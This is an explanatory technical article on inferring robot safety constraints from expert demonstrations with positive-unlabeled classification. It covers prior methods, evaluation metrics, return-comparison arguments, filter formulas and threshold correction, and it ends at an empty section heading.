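# Learning Safety Constraints from Safe Demonstrations by Positive-Unlabeled Classification

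## The problem: a constraint nobody wrote down

Constraint learning from demonstrations infers what a robot must avoid by using recordings of an expert who avoids it. Interest in the task has grown since about 2018, and a family of methods that first appeared in 2024 treats it as classification with incomplete labels. These methods label the states the expert visited as allowed, leave the states visited by a robot optimizing for reward unlabeled, and train a neural network to separate allowed states from forbidden ones. This approach is called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning.

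*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) illustrates the task with a robot arm that has to reach a target without going near some cups or passing over them. The reward is easy to write because shorter paths are better. The forbidden region is harder to specify, since the safe distance may depend on whether the obstacle is glass or metal, its shape, how densely the obstacles stand, and the user's taste. Few people could put that into a formula, but most could show the arm safe paths by guiding it past the cups a few times.

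If the arm only copied those motions, small errors could build up, because one step away from the expert's path can lead to more, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A copied motion is also of little use once the goal moves. The cups stay where they are, so an arm that has learned the region around them can plan new paths from new starting points.

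### The decision problem

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state s describes the situation at one moment; for the arm, it is the position of its tip in space. An action a is what the robot does next, here a velocity. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions that results: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. The return of a trajectory is its total discounted reward,

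r(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Write C\* for the set of all state-action pairs that the true constraint forbids. The robot's task is then to

maximize r(τ), subject to (sₜ, aₜ) ∉ C\* at every step t.

States in C\* are infeasible, and all other states are feasible. If C\* is known, the problem is constrained reinforcement learning, for which good algorithms exist. Constraint learning is the inverse problem, where the learner must recover C\* from the reward function and a set of demonstrations, which are trajectories from an expert who never enters C\*.

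The reward has to be known because, if both the reward and the constraint were unknown, many combinations of the two would explain the same behavior equally well. Liu and colleagues describe the known reward as the assumption that makes the problem manageable. This assumption is often mild, since much of what robot arms do is reach a goal by the shortest path. Other constraints may also be known, such as the laws of motion or the requirement to end at the goal. Peng and Billard discard any trajectory that breaks one of these, so that they cannot mistake a known constraint for the unknown one.

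The formula also limits which constraints are in scope. C\* does not change with time, and it applies to each state-action pair separately, classing it as either feasible or not. This excludes ordering rules such as "pick up the lid before the pot", because no single state breaks them. It also excludes soft constraints, which permit a little of something bad as long as the average stays low. A rule that varies with circumstances can still fit if the state includes those circumstances. For example, the safe gap between two merging cars depends on the weather, so a learner that cannot observe the weather has no fixed C\* to find.

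Many useful rules pass these tests, and not all of them are about obstacles. A general model of a car might include speeds up to 500 km/h, while the road has a limit of 100 km/h (a constraint on states) and the engine cannot accelerate the car at more than 4 m/s² (a constraint on actions).

The learner represents C\* by fitting a constraint function ζ, a neural network that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a state or state-action pair is to be feasible. Anything that scores at or below a cutoff, 0.5 in the simplest case, counts as infeasible. Peng and Billard give the network ψ(s, a) as input, where ψ is a feature map that the user chooses. For obstacles, ψ(s, a) = s, so the input is only position, while for a speed limit, ψ(s, a) = a, so the input is only velocity.

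ψ limits what the network can express, because two situations with the same ψ always get the same score. Suppose that near a cup, the arm may pass above the cup's height but not at that height. If ψ keeps the horizontal coordinates and drops the height, a permitted position and the forbidden one directly below it become the same input, and the network has to forbid both or permit both, however many demonstrations it gets. A narrow ψ does have advantages, since it leaves less to learn from the data, and a constraint function that uses only position can be transferred to a robot with a different body.

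### Constraint inference before 2024

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), from the University of Michigan, introduced the first of the methods that lead up to PU learning. It starts from the observation that a trajectory that does better than an optimal demonstration must break some unknown rule, or the expert would have taken it. The method divides the space into cells and marks each one safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and every better trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell. An integer program, which optimizes over whole-number choices, searches for a marking that meets all these conditions. The method finds better trajectories by hit-and-run sampling, which starts from one such trajectory and repeatedly changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it better than the demonstration.

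In a small example of theirs, a 5 × 5 grid has 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, about 33.5 million. Four demonstrations alone cut that number to 256, and adding the better trajectories cut it to three. No further trajectory could narrow these down, because every better trajectory that crossed one of the two cells still in doubt also crossed another cell that could explain why it was unsafe.

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with dimension, which rules out a grid for an arm with seven joints. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's 2019 follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, instead describes the unsafe set with a few parameters, as a union of simple shapes such as boxes, and applies the method to a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor.

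Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which constraint best explains the demonstrations. They assumed a good but imperfect expert, for whom a feasible trajectory's probability is proportional to e raised to its return and an infeasible one's is zero. Forbidding a state rules out every trajectory through it and makes the remaining trajectories more likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. Taken literally, this rule forbids everything the expert did not do. To avoid that, Scobee and Sastry considered only single states, actions or features, added them one at a time, and stopped when the next one improved the fit too little. In a test on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, the method found the obstacle but also marked three unrelated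 spots. The method needs a finite list of candidate constraints and a model of how actions change the state.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a neural network. Later papers call its method maximum-entropy constraint learning (MECL) and date it to 2021, when it was published at a conference. MECL alternates between training a policy to maximize return under the current constraint function and adjusting that function so that demonstrations score higher and the policy's trajectories score lower. These two adjustments can conflict where the trajectories overlap. MECL needs a simulator but no equations of motion, and it handles continuous states. The tests were simple. One used a race track on a small grid, and the others used two simulated walking robots, with 18 and 113 state dimensions, that had to stay out of the region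 x < −3.

Anwar and colleagues also tried a simpler method, an ordinary classifier trained to tell the policy's trajectories from the expert's. When they applied its constraint to robots with different bodies, those robots never broke the true rule. But they earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraint, probably because the classifier forbade far too much.

Peng and Billard base their case for a new approach on the limits of these methods. The Michigan group's approach needs either a known kind of shape or, in later versions, a differentiable model of the robot and its surroundings. Scobee and Sastry's method needs a list of candidate constraints. MECL needs none of these, but its published successes were on flat boundaries. Nobody had shown a method that learns a curved, irregular region in a continuous space with no prior knowledge of its shape and only a simulator to run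 the robot in.

The 2019 method's limit on shape is a little weaker than it sounds because, as Chou and colleagues note, enough boxes can approximate any open region. In practice, though, nobody knows how many boxes to allow. With too few, the method loses its guarantee that every region it marks as surely unsafe really is unsafe. The data alone cannot supply a number that is sure to be enough, since part of the constraint may never have affected any demonstration. With a neural network, the user doesn't have to choose a number of boxes, but there is no such guarantee.

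### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

An ordinary two-class classifier trains on labeled examples of both classes. In positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, it has labeled examples of only one class, the positives, and unlabeled examples that may belong to either. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but rarely the ones a patient does not have. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a patient whose record does not mention it may still have it.

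Their illustration has four patients. Two of them, aged 63 and 34, have diabetes, but only the 63-year-old has been diagnosed. A classifier that treats the other three as healthy learns that the 34-year-old's fatigue and blurred vision are signs of health. If it treats them as unlabeled instead, it can still detect that the 34-year-old resembles the diagnosed patient in some respects.

The robot's problem has the same structure. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, which came out shortly before their paper with the cups, were by their own account the first to treat it this way. The positive class is the feasible states. Demonstrated states are the diagnosed patients: their label is certain, given an expert who never broke the rule. States that the learned policy visits are everyone else. A policy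 trajectory with a suspiciously high return probably crosses the forbidden region somewhere, but most of its states may be harmless, and the return does not reveal which ones are at fault. (In medicine "positive" is the bad news. Here it is the good news.)

The comparison with a hospital is imperfect because a hospital takes its patients as they come, while the robot's learner produces its own unlabeled examples by running a policy. A different policy would produce different examples. If no policy enters a region, the network has no examples from it, and its score there is a guess.

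An unlabeled example may be a true negative or a positive that nobody labeled. The data alone don't show which, so every PU method adds an assumption, either about how the labels were produced or about how the two classes are arranged in space. Peng and Billard's first paper makes an assumption about the labels, which is in effect that the policy spends its time in much the same places as the expert within the feasible region. Their second paper, which introduces PUCL, makes an assumption about the arrangement of the classes, which is that states far from every demonstration are infeasible. Both assumptions can fail, but in different circumstances.

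### Measuring a fitted constraint

Researchers evaluate a constraint function by comparing it with the true constraint on a test problem where the true constraint is known. Four measures are common, and all of them can be defined using a grid of 25 cells. Suppose the true forbidden region is the six cells in columns b to d of rows 2 and 3, and the fitted function marks as forbidden the eight cells in columns c and d of rows 1 to 4.

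| Row | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | free | false alarm | false alarm | free |
| 2 | free | missed | correct | correct | free |
| 3 | free | missed | correct | correct | free |
| 4 | free | free | false alarm | false alarm | free |
| 5 | free | free | free | free | free |

Precision is the share of the predicted infeasible region that is truly infeasible, here 4 of 8 cells, or 50%. Recall is the share of the truly infeasible region that the function finds, here 4 of 6 cells, or 67%. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the two regions divided by the area they cover together, here 4 of 10 cells, or 0.40. In a continuous space, Peng and Billard sample points evenly and count those instead.

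IoU penalizes both kinds of error and is related to precision and recall by 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. Recall alone is not enough, because a function that forbids the whole grid has 100% recall but leaves the robot unable to go anywhere. The precision and IoU of that function are both 6/25, or 24%.

Precision and recall here measure how well the function identifies infeasible cells, whereas in PU learning the positive class is the feasible one. High recall therefore means that the function missed few dangerous states, not that it recognized most of the safe ones.

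The fourth measure, the unsafe rate, is the share of time steps at which the learned policy violates the true constraint. Suppose a robot crosses the grid from row 5 to row 1 by the shortest path that the fitted function permits. If it starts in column b, it goes straight up because the fitted function forbids nothing in that column, and two of its five states are infeasible. If it starts in column e, it also goes straight up but violates nothing. The unsafe rate is 40% for the first trip, zero for the second, and 20% for both together. It therefore depends on the chosen starts and goals, even when the fitted region and its IoU of 0.40 stay the same. The unsafe rate also doesn't count false alarms, which force the robot to take detours and sometimes keep it from completing the task, but never cause a violation.

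All four measures require the true constraint, C\*. Researchers can use them in experiments because they write C\* themselves and hide it from the learner. A user who has only demonstrations can check that the learned function accepts the states the expert visited, but has no similar way to check the states it forbids.

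## Why a higher return points to a violation

The demonstrations contain no examples of what the robot must avoid, so evidence of that has to come from comparing returns. Both of Peng and Billard's methods treat a higher return than the demonstration's as evidence of a violation, an inference that Chou and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Suppose the tip of a robot arm has to reach a goal 95 cm away, and a cup stands halfway along the straight line to it. The user wants the tip to stay out of a circle of radius 15 cm around the cup, but the robot is not given this constraint. The reward is minus the length of the path. An expert's best path follows a straight line that just touches the circle, goes along its edge, and leaves on another straight line to the goal, for a total of 99.8 cm. A policy that maximizes only the reward goes straight through the circle in 95 cm, so its return is higher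 than the expert's, at −95 compared with −99.8.

### The argument and its proof

In general, the inference has four premises:

1. The learner knows the whole reward function.
2. The expert's trajectory has the highest return of all feasible trajectories from its starting state.
3. The policy starts from the same state and satisfies every known constraint, such as the laws of motion and the need to reach the goal.
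4. The policy's trajectory has a higher return than the expert's.

It follows that the policy's trajectory contains at least one infeasible state or action. If every state and action in it were feasible, the expert could have taken the same trajectory, and by premise 2 the policy's return could not exceed the expert's, which contradicts premise 4.

The argument depends on the known constraints in premise 3. When the reward is minus path length, a robot that never moves earns a return of zero, which is higher than any expert's. This higher return is not evidence of a hidden obstacle, because the robot failed to reach the goal. The learner must therefore discard such trajectories, as Peng and Billard do.

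The argument also does not show that a trajectory with a lower return is safe. A 110 cm path that passes through the circle is infeasible, yet its return is lower than the expert's.

### Experts who are nearly optimal

Few experts are perfect, so Peng and Billard weaken premise 2 in the PUCL paper. They assume that every demonstration τᴰ is feasible and satisfies

(1 − δ) r(τ\*) ≤ r(τᴰ),

where τ\* is the best feasible trajectory and δ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With δ = 0 the expert is optimal. If returns are positive and δ = 0.03, a demonstration that earns 100 shows that no feasible trajectory can earn more than 100/0.97, or 103.1. A policy trajectory that earns more than 103.1 must then be infeasible, while one that earns 102 may only be a better way of obeying the rule.

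The user sets δ according to how much they trust the expert, because δ can't be calculated from the demonstrations: r(τ\*) depends on the constraint being learned.

The argument cannot detect a constraint that lowers the expert's return by less than the allowance for the expert's mistakes. In the example, avoiding the circle makes the path 5% longer. If the user believes that the expert's paths may be up to 10% longer than necessary, a slightly careless expert might produce a 99.8 cm path even on an empty table. The straight path is then not evidence of a constraint, and the cup goes undetected.

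### Comparing short segments

A trajectory may have hundreds of steps, and comparing total returns doesn't show where the violation happened. Comparing short segments would help, but a segment can earn more than the expert's without containing a violation. Suppose a robot earns a point for each meter of progress toward a goal on the far side of a U-shaped forbidden region. If it walks into the open end of the U, it earns three points in three steps without breaking any rule, while the expert, who starts sideways to get around the U, earns nothing in the same three steps. The drawback of the robot's route only appears later, when it has to walk back out.

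Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, solve this by adding the value of the place where the segment ends. Their Lemma 1 starts from a state on the expert's trajectory and considers any alternative sequence of H actions. The value-augmented return of that sequence is

J = Σₕ γʰ r(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V\*(s_H), with h running from 0 to H − 1,

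where V\*(s_H) is the highest return that a feasible trajectory can still earn from s_H in the remaining time. If no feasible trajectory exists from there, V\* is minus infinity. The lemma states that if J is higher for the alternative than for the expert's own actions, at least one of the alternative's H state-action pairs is infeasible.

Suppose again, for contradiction, that all H pairs were feasible. There must then be a feasible way to continue, because otherwise J would be minus infinity and could not be the higher of the two. So the robot could take the alternative actions and then the best feasible continuation. This trajectory would be feasible and earn more than the expert does from the same state, which is impossible if the expert is optimal. In the example of the U, V\* accounts for the walk back out, so the detour into the dead end no longer looks better than the expert's route.

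The lemma cannot detect a violation in a segment that ends inside the forbidden region, because that segment has a V\* of minus infinity. It can only detect violations in segments that leave the region again. At 5 cm per step, crossing the middle of the circle around the cup takes seven steps, so a comparison over three or four steps would miss the violation.

V\* also depends on the unknown constraint. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an estimate based on the expert's returns, along with a learned model of the robot's motion, to generate alternatives without running them. They describe the lemma's assumptions as sufficient conditions that they do not expect to hold exactly. For example, the lemma assumes a globally optimal expert, but their method is meant for demonstrations that are only locally optimal. An expert who passes an obstacle on its longer side is locally optimal, since no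 small change would shorten the path, but a legal path on the other side is shorter.

### From a trajectory to its states

We can know that a trajectory broke the rule somewhere without knowing which states are forbidden. If we record the straight path past the cup every 5 cm, from 0 to 95 cm, we get 20 states. The circle extends from 32.5 to 62.5 cm, so the six states from 35 to 60 cm are infeasible and the other 14 are feasible.

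The learner has no access to the circle. The demonstration passes through the start and the goal, so both are feasible, which leaves 18 states in doubt. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to label these states as feasible or infeasible, and the higher return rules out only the one in which all 18 are feasible.

An ordinary classifier would be trained with all 18 states labeled infeasible. Those labels would be consistent with the evidence, but 12 of them would be wrong. Peng and Billard therefore leave the states unlabeled.

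A return comparison can identify a single infeasible state only if the learner already knows that every other state on the trajectory is feasible. On a grid the learner sometimes knows this, because the policy and the expert pass through the same cells. In a continuous space the two almost never visit exactly the same point, so the learner has to combine the return comparison with one of the PU assumptions.

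### Where the premises fail

Habit is the simplest reason an expert may not be optimal. Suppose the expert normally works with a bulkier arm and always stays 25 cm from the cup, taking a path 108.5 cm long. A policy that stays 20 cm away takes a 103.6 cm path. It obeys the rule and has the higher return, so the argument wrongly implies that it is a violation. An allowance of 9% would prevent this error. But if a careful expert demonstrated a 99.8 cm path, the same allowance would miss even the straight path through the circle.

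Peng and Billard's demonstrations have a milder form of the problem. They came from a reinforcement learning agent that had access to the true constraint and was trained to keep some randomness in its actions. Peng and Billard call this agent suboptimal, yet they set δ to 0 in their two-dimensional reaching task. Some feasible paths in that task may therefore earn a higher return than the demonstrations.

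A missing reward term can cause the same error even when the expert acts perfectly. Suppose nothing is forbidden near the cup, but the table is rough inside the circle, so each centimeter there counts as two for the expert. The straight path then counts as 125, while the way around still counts as 99.8. The expert never cuts across even a small part of the circle, because following the edge is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times as long. The demonstration is therefore identical to one made around a real obstacle, and a learner that accounts only for path length will infer that the circle is forbidden. If the user later moved the goal inside the circle, the robot would not go there, although the expert would.

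Data of this kind cannot separate the two explanations, no matter how much is collected. Gaurav (2023), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, addresses this difficulty by also limiting the problem to a single constraint. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a known reward as a limitation of their method.

Noise also makes the comparison unreliable. If a robot's wheels slip at random, its return varies from run to run. A policy that behaves exactly as the expert does will then beat the matching demonstration in about half of all runs by luck, and by this argument each of those runs would be a violation. The PUCL paper avoids this by assuming a deterministic environment. In their first paper, Peng and Billard assume an expert who maximizes the average return, but they still compare individual trajectories. Comparing averages would be sounder in a noisy environment,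 because a policy whose true average return is higher than any feasible policy can achieve must sometimes break the rule. However, the average can't be used to identify the runs in which it does.

The last hard case is a constraint that never reduces the expert's reward. All four premises hold, but the learner has no evidence of the constraint. In the example, any path shorter than 99.8 cm stays within about 15 cm of the straight line, so the demonstration provides no evidence about anything farther out. A second cup 30 cm to the side, with a forbidden circle of 10 cm around it, would leave the demonstration unchanged, and no better trajectory would enter that circle. Only a demonstration with a different start or goal could reveal this constraint.

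The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for constrained optimization give a local version of this result. Zhang and colleagues write the constraint as c(s, a) ≤ 0 and attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to it at each step, which roughly measures how much return the expert would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. At an optimum, λ times c is zero. Where the expert is strictly within the limit, c is negative, so λ must be zero and the constraint drops out of the optimality equations. A method that relies only on the KKT conditions therefore learns nothing about the constraint from a trajectory that never touches its boundary.

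Comparing returns can sometimes reveal a constraint that the multipliers miss. Suppose a known wall has two doors, and an unwritten rule forbids the nearer one. The expert uses the farther door and never comes close to the forbidden one, so the rule's multipliers are all zero. A policy that takes the nearer door still earns a higher return than the expert, which exposes the rule.

Peng and Billard found that parts of the region they learned in an obstacle task were wrong, which they attribute to having few demonstrations that covered a limited area. They regard this as a basic difficulty of learning constraints without prior knowledge that no algorithm could remove, and they are right about constraints that the data give no evidence of.

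### The policy filter and negative returns

Both PU methods apply the argument through a policy filter, which keeps a policy trajectory only if its return compares well enough with that of the demonstration from the same start. The filter also helps with badly trained policies. Peng and Billard update the policy for only a limited number of steps each round, because full training would take too long, and the resulting policy is sometimes poor and may pass needlessly through harmless places. If the learner took those places to be forbidden, the next policy would have to avoid them and could be even worse.

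In the first paper, Peng and Billard keep a trajectory τ if

r(τ) ≥ (1 + α) r(τᴰ),

where α is a margin that the user chooses. The PUCL paper uses the δ of its suboptimality assumption instead and keeps τ if

(1 − δ) r(τ) ≥ r(τᴰ).

For positive returns, the two rules are almost the same, since a δ of 0.03 corresponds to an α of about 0.031. Both require the policy to do better than the expert by a margin.

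When returns are negative, the margin changes direction. Let L be the length of the policy's path and Lᴰ the length of the demonstration. With r = −L and δ = 0.03, the PUCL filter becomes −0.97 L ≥ −Lᴰ, or L ≤ 1.031 Lᴰ. It keeps paths up to about 3% longer than the demonstration, although it should require them to be shorter. Raising δ, which is supposed to make the filter stricter to account for an imperfect expert, makes it looser.

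The formula also changed between versions. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning (PUCL) for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions* (Peng and Billard, August 2024), the first version of the PUCL paper, gave the rule as r(τ) ≥ (1 − δ) r(τᴰ). This rule works for negative returns but fails for positive ones. The table gives the lowest return that each filter accepts with a margin of 0.03.

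| Filter | Demonstration earns +100 | Demonstration earns −100 |
|---|---|---|
| First paper: r(τ) ≥ (1 + α) r(τᴰ) | +103 (stricter) | −103 (looser) |
| PUCL, August 2024: r(τ) ≥ (1 − δ) r(τᴰ) | +97 (looser) | −97 (stricter) |
| PUCL, final version: (1 − δ) r(τ) ≥ r(τᴰ) | +103.1 (stricter) | −103.1 (looser) |

The first paper avoids the problem through its choice of margins. Its obstacle task has negative returns, because the robot loses reward at each step in proportion to its distance from the target, but α is 0 there. The other two tasks reward movement and use an α of 0.05. The PUCL paper runs into the problem in its three-dimensional reaching task, which combines a reward of minus path length with a δ of 0.03. The final formula fails when returns are negative and the margin is positive.

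The suboptimality assumption has the same flaw. With r = −L, the condition (1 − δ) r(τ\*) ≤ r(τᴰ) requires the demonstration to be at least 3% shorter than the shortest feasible path, which no feasible demonstration can be. These flaws are in the printed formulas, and the code that Peng and Billard released may compute the filter differently.

The looser filter lets in trajectories that obey the rule throughout, though it does not by itself label any state as infeasible. In the cup example, it would accept paths of up to 102.9 cm. If the expert passed the cup on the left, a legal 99.8 cm path on the right would get through. (It would get through even with δ = 0, because the filter accepts ties.) Much of that path lies far from the demonstration, and PUCL treats distance from the demonstrations as a sign of infeasibility, so the learner could forbid a safe route.

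Requiring (1 + δ) L < Lᴰ fixes the problem for path lengths. In the example, this keeps only paths shorter than 96.9 cm, and the straight path still passes. A more general fix, which works for returns of either sign, replaces the percentage with a fixed amount ε and requires r(τ) > r(τᴰ) + ε, where ε is the most return the expert could have lost through imperfection.

A fixed margin ε also removes the dependence on where the zero of the reward scale lies. Suppose the user adds a bonus of 1,000 points for reaching the goal. The best path stays the same, but the expert's return in the example becomes 900.2 and the straight path's becomes 905. The final PUCL filter with δ = 0.03 would then require a return of at least 928, so it would reject the straight path even though that path goes through the forbidden circle. With a fixed ε of 3 points, the straight path passes the filter both before and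 after the bonus.

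## Correcting the threshold of an ordinary classifier

Peng and Billard's first method trains an ordinary two-class classifier as if every state on the trajectories that pass the policy filter were infeasible, then lowers the cutoff to compensate for the wrong labels. *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes a version with the same main steps as the one in their memory-replay paper but some different settings.

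### The naive classifier

Without the lower cutoff, this is the simple classifier that Anwar and colleagues used as a baseline. Bekker and Davis call its assumption, that every unlabeled example is negative, the simplest and most naive one in PU learning. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

−(1/N) Σ log ζ(s) − (1/M) Σ log(1 − ζ(s)),

where the first sum runs over the N demonstrated states and the second over the M policy states. The loss is high when a demonstrated state has a low score or a policy state has a high one. Peng and Billard divide each sum by its own number of states, so the two sets have equal weight even if one is much larger.

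Take a small patch of the state space, and let D be the share of the expert's time steps that fall in it and P the share of the policy's. The patch adds −D log ζ − P log(1 − ζ) to the loss, which is smallest when

ζ = D / (D + P).

A patch that only the expert visits scores 1, and one that only the policy visits scores 0. If both visit it equally often, it scores 0.5, which is the usual cutoff, so random variation in sampling decides whether it counts as feasible. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a policy that behaves just like the expert visits the same states, all of which score about 0.5.

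A score of 0.5 also causes trouble if it is used directly to train the policy. Anwar and colleagues assign the robot a cost of 1 − ζ and require the total cost to stay within a limit at or near zero. They enforce this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that keeps rising while the robot is over the limit. Even a robot that copies the expert perfectly incurs a cost of 0.5 in every state they share, so it is always over the limit, and the penalty eventually outweighs the reward.

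Peng and Billard reran Anwar and colleagues' code on one of the simulated walking robots and saw this happen. The naive classifier and MECL learned about equally accurate constraints, but the robot trained with the naive classifier earned less reward, and the multiplier kept rising. When Peng and Billard counted only scores below 0.2 as infeasible, the multiplier leveled off and the reward eventually matched MECL's. In this task, the naive classifier's low reward came mainly from how the policy's training used its scores. The rerun did not cover the tests on robots with different bodies, where the classifier may really have forbidden too much.

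### How MECL scores shared states

MECL changes the score in proportion to the average gradient of log ζ over the demonstrations minus its average over the policy's trajectories. For a single patch, this amounts to increasing (D − P) log ζ. If D and P are equal, the terms cancel and the score doesn't change. If P is larger, lowering the score always increases this expression, so the score falls toward 0.

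Peng and Billard write that on a state visited by both expert and policy, MECL's loss makes the score 0, while the naive classifier's makes it 0.5. The claim about MECL is too strong when the two visit equally often, but MECL's score does fall toward 0 whenever the policy visits more often. If the expert spends 2.0% of its time in a patch and the policy 2.2%, the naive classifier gives the patch a score of 0.48. MECL keeps lowering the score for as long as the imbalance lasts, even though the imbalance is tiny and the expert has shown the patch to be safe.

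Two parts of MECL soften this effect. One is a regularizer, an extra term in the objective that favors scores close to 1. The other is a weight on each policy state. Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older policy for several updates, and weight each state by its current score divided by its score under the constraint that the older policy was trained on, so the weight falls as the score falls. Without the regularizer, the two averages balance once the score has fallen to D/P of its starting value, so in the example a score of 1 would stop at 0.91. If the next policy had the same excess, the score would fall again, to 0.83.

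In theory, the next policy would visit the lower-scoring region less, until its visits matched the expert's. But a half-trained policy may spend extra time in a harmless region for reasons unrelated to the constraint. In the PUCL paper, Peng and Billard conclude that such losses slow training and tend to classify safe demonstrated states as infeasible.

### From labeled to feasible

The naive classifier's score estimates Pr(labeled | s), the probability that a training example at s comes from a demonstration. The robot needs Pr(feasible | s), the probability that the state is allowed. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) explains a "safe" action as one within the range of the expert's demonstrations, but an action can be safe even if the expert never demonstrated it.

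Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to get from the probability that an example is labeled to the probability that it is positive. They assume that positive examples are labeled completely at random, which for the robot means that a feasible example has the same chance of being labeled wherever it lies. That chance is the label frequency f, the share of all feasible samples in the training data that come from demonstrations.

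The derivation has three steps:

1. Every labeled state is feasible, so Pr(labeled | s) = Pr(feasible and labeled | s).
2. By the rule for joint probabilities, this equals Pr(feasible | s) × Pr(labeled | feasible, s).
3. By the random-labeling assumption, the second factor is f, whatever s is. Therefore Pr(labeled | s) = f × Pr(feasible | s).

Dividing the classifier's output by f gives the probability that the state is feasible. That probability is above 0.5 exactly when the output is above 0.5f, so lowering the cutoff to 0.5f corrects the classifier without retraining.

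Suppose f = 0.4 and the classifier's output at some state is 0.3. The state is then feasible with probability 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The old cutoff of 0.5 rejects the state, while the new cutoff of 0.2 accepts it. The old cutoff would reject every state, including the demonstrated ones, because no output can be higher than f if the assumption holds and the classifier is accurate.

Elkan and Noto tested the correction on 2,453 records of proteins known to take part in signaling across cell membranes and 4,906 unlabeled records, 348 of which also belonged to this group. The corrected classifier got 95.0% of the records right, compared with 96.0% for one trained on the true labels. The label frequency was 0.876, so the test needed only a small correction to the threshold, from 0.5 to about 0.44. In a simulated example with a label frequency of 0.2, they estimated the frequency as 0.193 from only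 20 labeled examples.

The robot's problem is simpler than diagnosis in that each state is either permitted or forbidden, while two patients with the same symptoms may have different diseases. Under the assumption, an ideal classifier would therefore output only f in the feasible region and 0 in the forbidden one, and any cutoff between them would work. A feasibility probability of 0.75 reflects limited data, or a network whose output changes too gradually to follow a sharp boundary, rather than a state that is forbidden a quarter of the time.

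The correction also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so if the classifier scores a harmless state below a forbidden one, no choice of f will put both on the correct side of the cutoff.

### What random labeling requires of a robot

The robot's labels depend on where the expert chose to go, whereas a patient's record may lack a diagnosis by chance. The robot's labeling is random only if the expert and the policy divide their time across the feasible region in the same proportions. The fraction of their total time spent there can differ, since the policy also visits the forbidden region.

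Peng and Billard's Point-Circle task is one example that fits. A robot earns reward for moving clockwise around a circle of radius 10, but must stay between two unseen walls at x = −6 and x = 6. The reward leads both the expert and the policy to the same two arcs, at the top and bottom of the circle, but only the policy goes outside the walls.

This fits a simplified version well. Suppose both robots lap at a steady speed, and the expert follows the circle except where it passes beyond the walls, where the expert runs straight along them instead. The expert's lap is 57.7 units long and the policy's is 62.8, so the expert spends a slightly larger share of its time on the arcs they share. Those arcs score 0.52, just above the old cutoff, while the stretches along the walls, where only the expert goes, score 1.

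This technically breaks the assumption, because the chance of a label is 0.52 on the arcs and 1 along the walls. But the error is harmless, because extra visits by the expert only raise the score of states that are feasible. The harm comes from feasible states that the policy visits much more than the expert does.

Detours have many such places. In Peng and Billard's other task, Point-Obstacle, the robot starts near (0, −8) and must reach (0, 10). A rectangular obstacle from x = −2 to 5 and y = −2 to 2 is in the way, and a known wall blocks the left side. A policy that hasn't yet found the obstacle goes straight up. An expert who takes the shortest way around heads for the obstacle's lower right corner, and by y = −4 is more than 3 units to the right of the policy's path. The point (0, −4) is feasible, but only the policy goes there, so its score is close to 0, like the scores of points inside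 the obstacle. Dividing by f leaves them all close to 0.

In the earlier cup example, this error would make the robot lose twice as much of the straight path as it should. Six states on the path are infeasible. Another six, at 20 to 30 cm and at 65 to 75 cm, are harmless but lie more than 5 cm from the demonstration. A network that can distinguish points 5 cm apart would score all 12 near 0.

Bekker and Davis describe a more general model, in which the chance that a positive example is labeled, which they call its propensity score, varies from one example to another. For instance, a patient with severe symptoms is more likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. With the right propensity score for each state, the learner could correct for the expert's choice of route. But the learner doesn't have those scores. A low classifier output for a state on a detour could mean either that the state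 is forbidden or that the expert had no reason to go there.

### Choosing the label frequency

Peng and Billard suggest two ways to set f. One is to use the classifier's highest output on any demonstrated state. If at least one of those states is certainly feasible, the classifier's output for it should equal f. All of them are certainly feasible by the definition of a demonstration.

Elkan and Noto considered the same estimate but preferred the average output over labeled examples held out of training. A maximum depends on a single example, so it is much more sensitive to noise. Another problem in the robot's case is that the maximum comes from places that only the expert visits. In the simplified circle task, the policy spends 41% of its time between the walls, and the true label frequency is 0.71. The average output on the demonstrations is close, at 0.79. The maximum is 1 because of the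 runs along the walls, so the cutoff stays at 0.5, uncorrected. The same thing happens whenever the expert takes a detour that the policy doesn't.

The other way is to treat f as a setting that expresses the user's belief about the constraint. Peng and Billard do this and set f to 0.4, which gives a cutoff of 0.2. They describe a higher f as a belief that infeasible states are denser in the state space. A higher f does make the learned constraint stricter, but the true label frequency depends on the policy as well as the state space. As the policy learns to avoid the forbidden region, more of its states are feasible and the label frequency falls, even though the region hasn't changed.

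### What the published cutoffs imply

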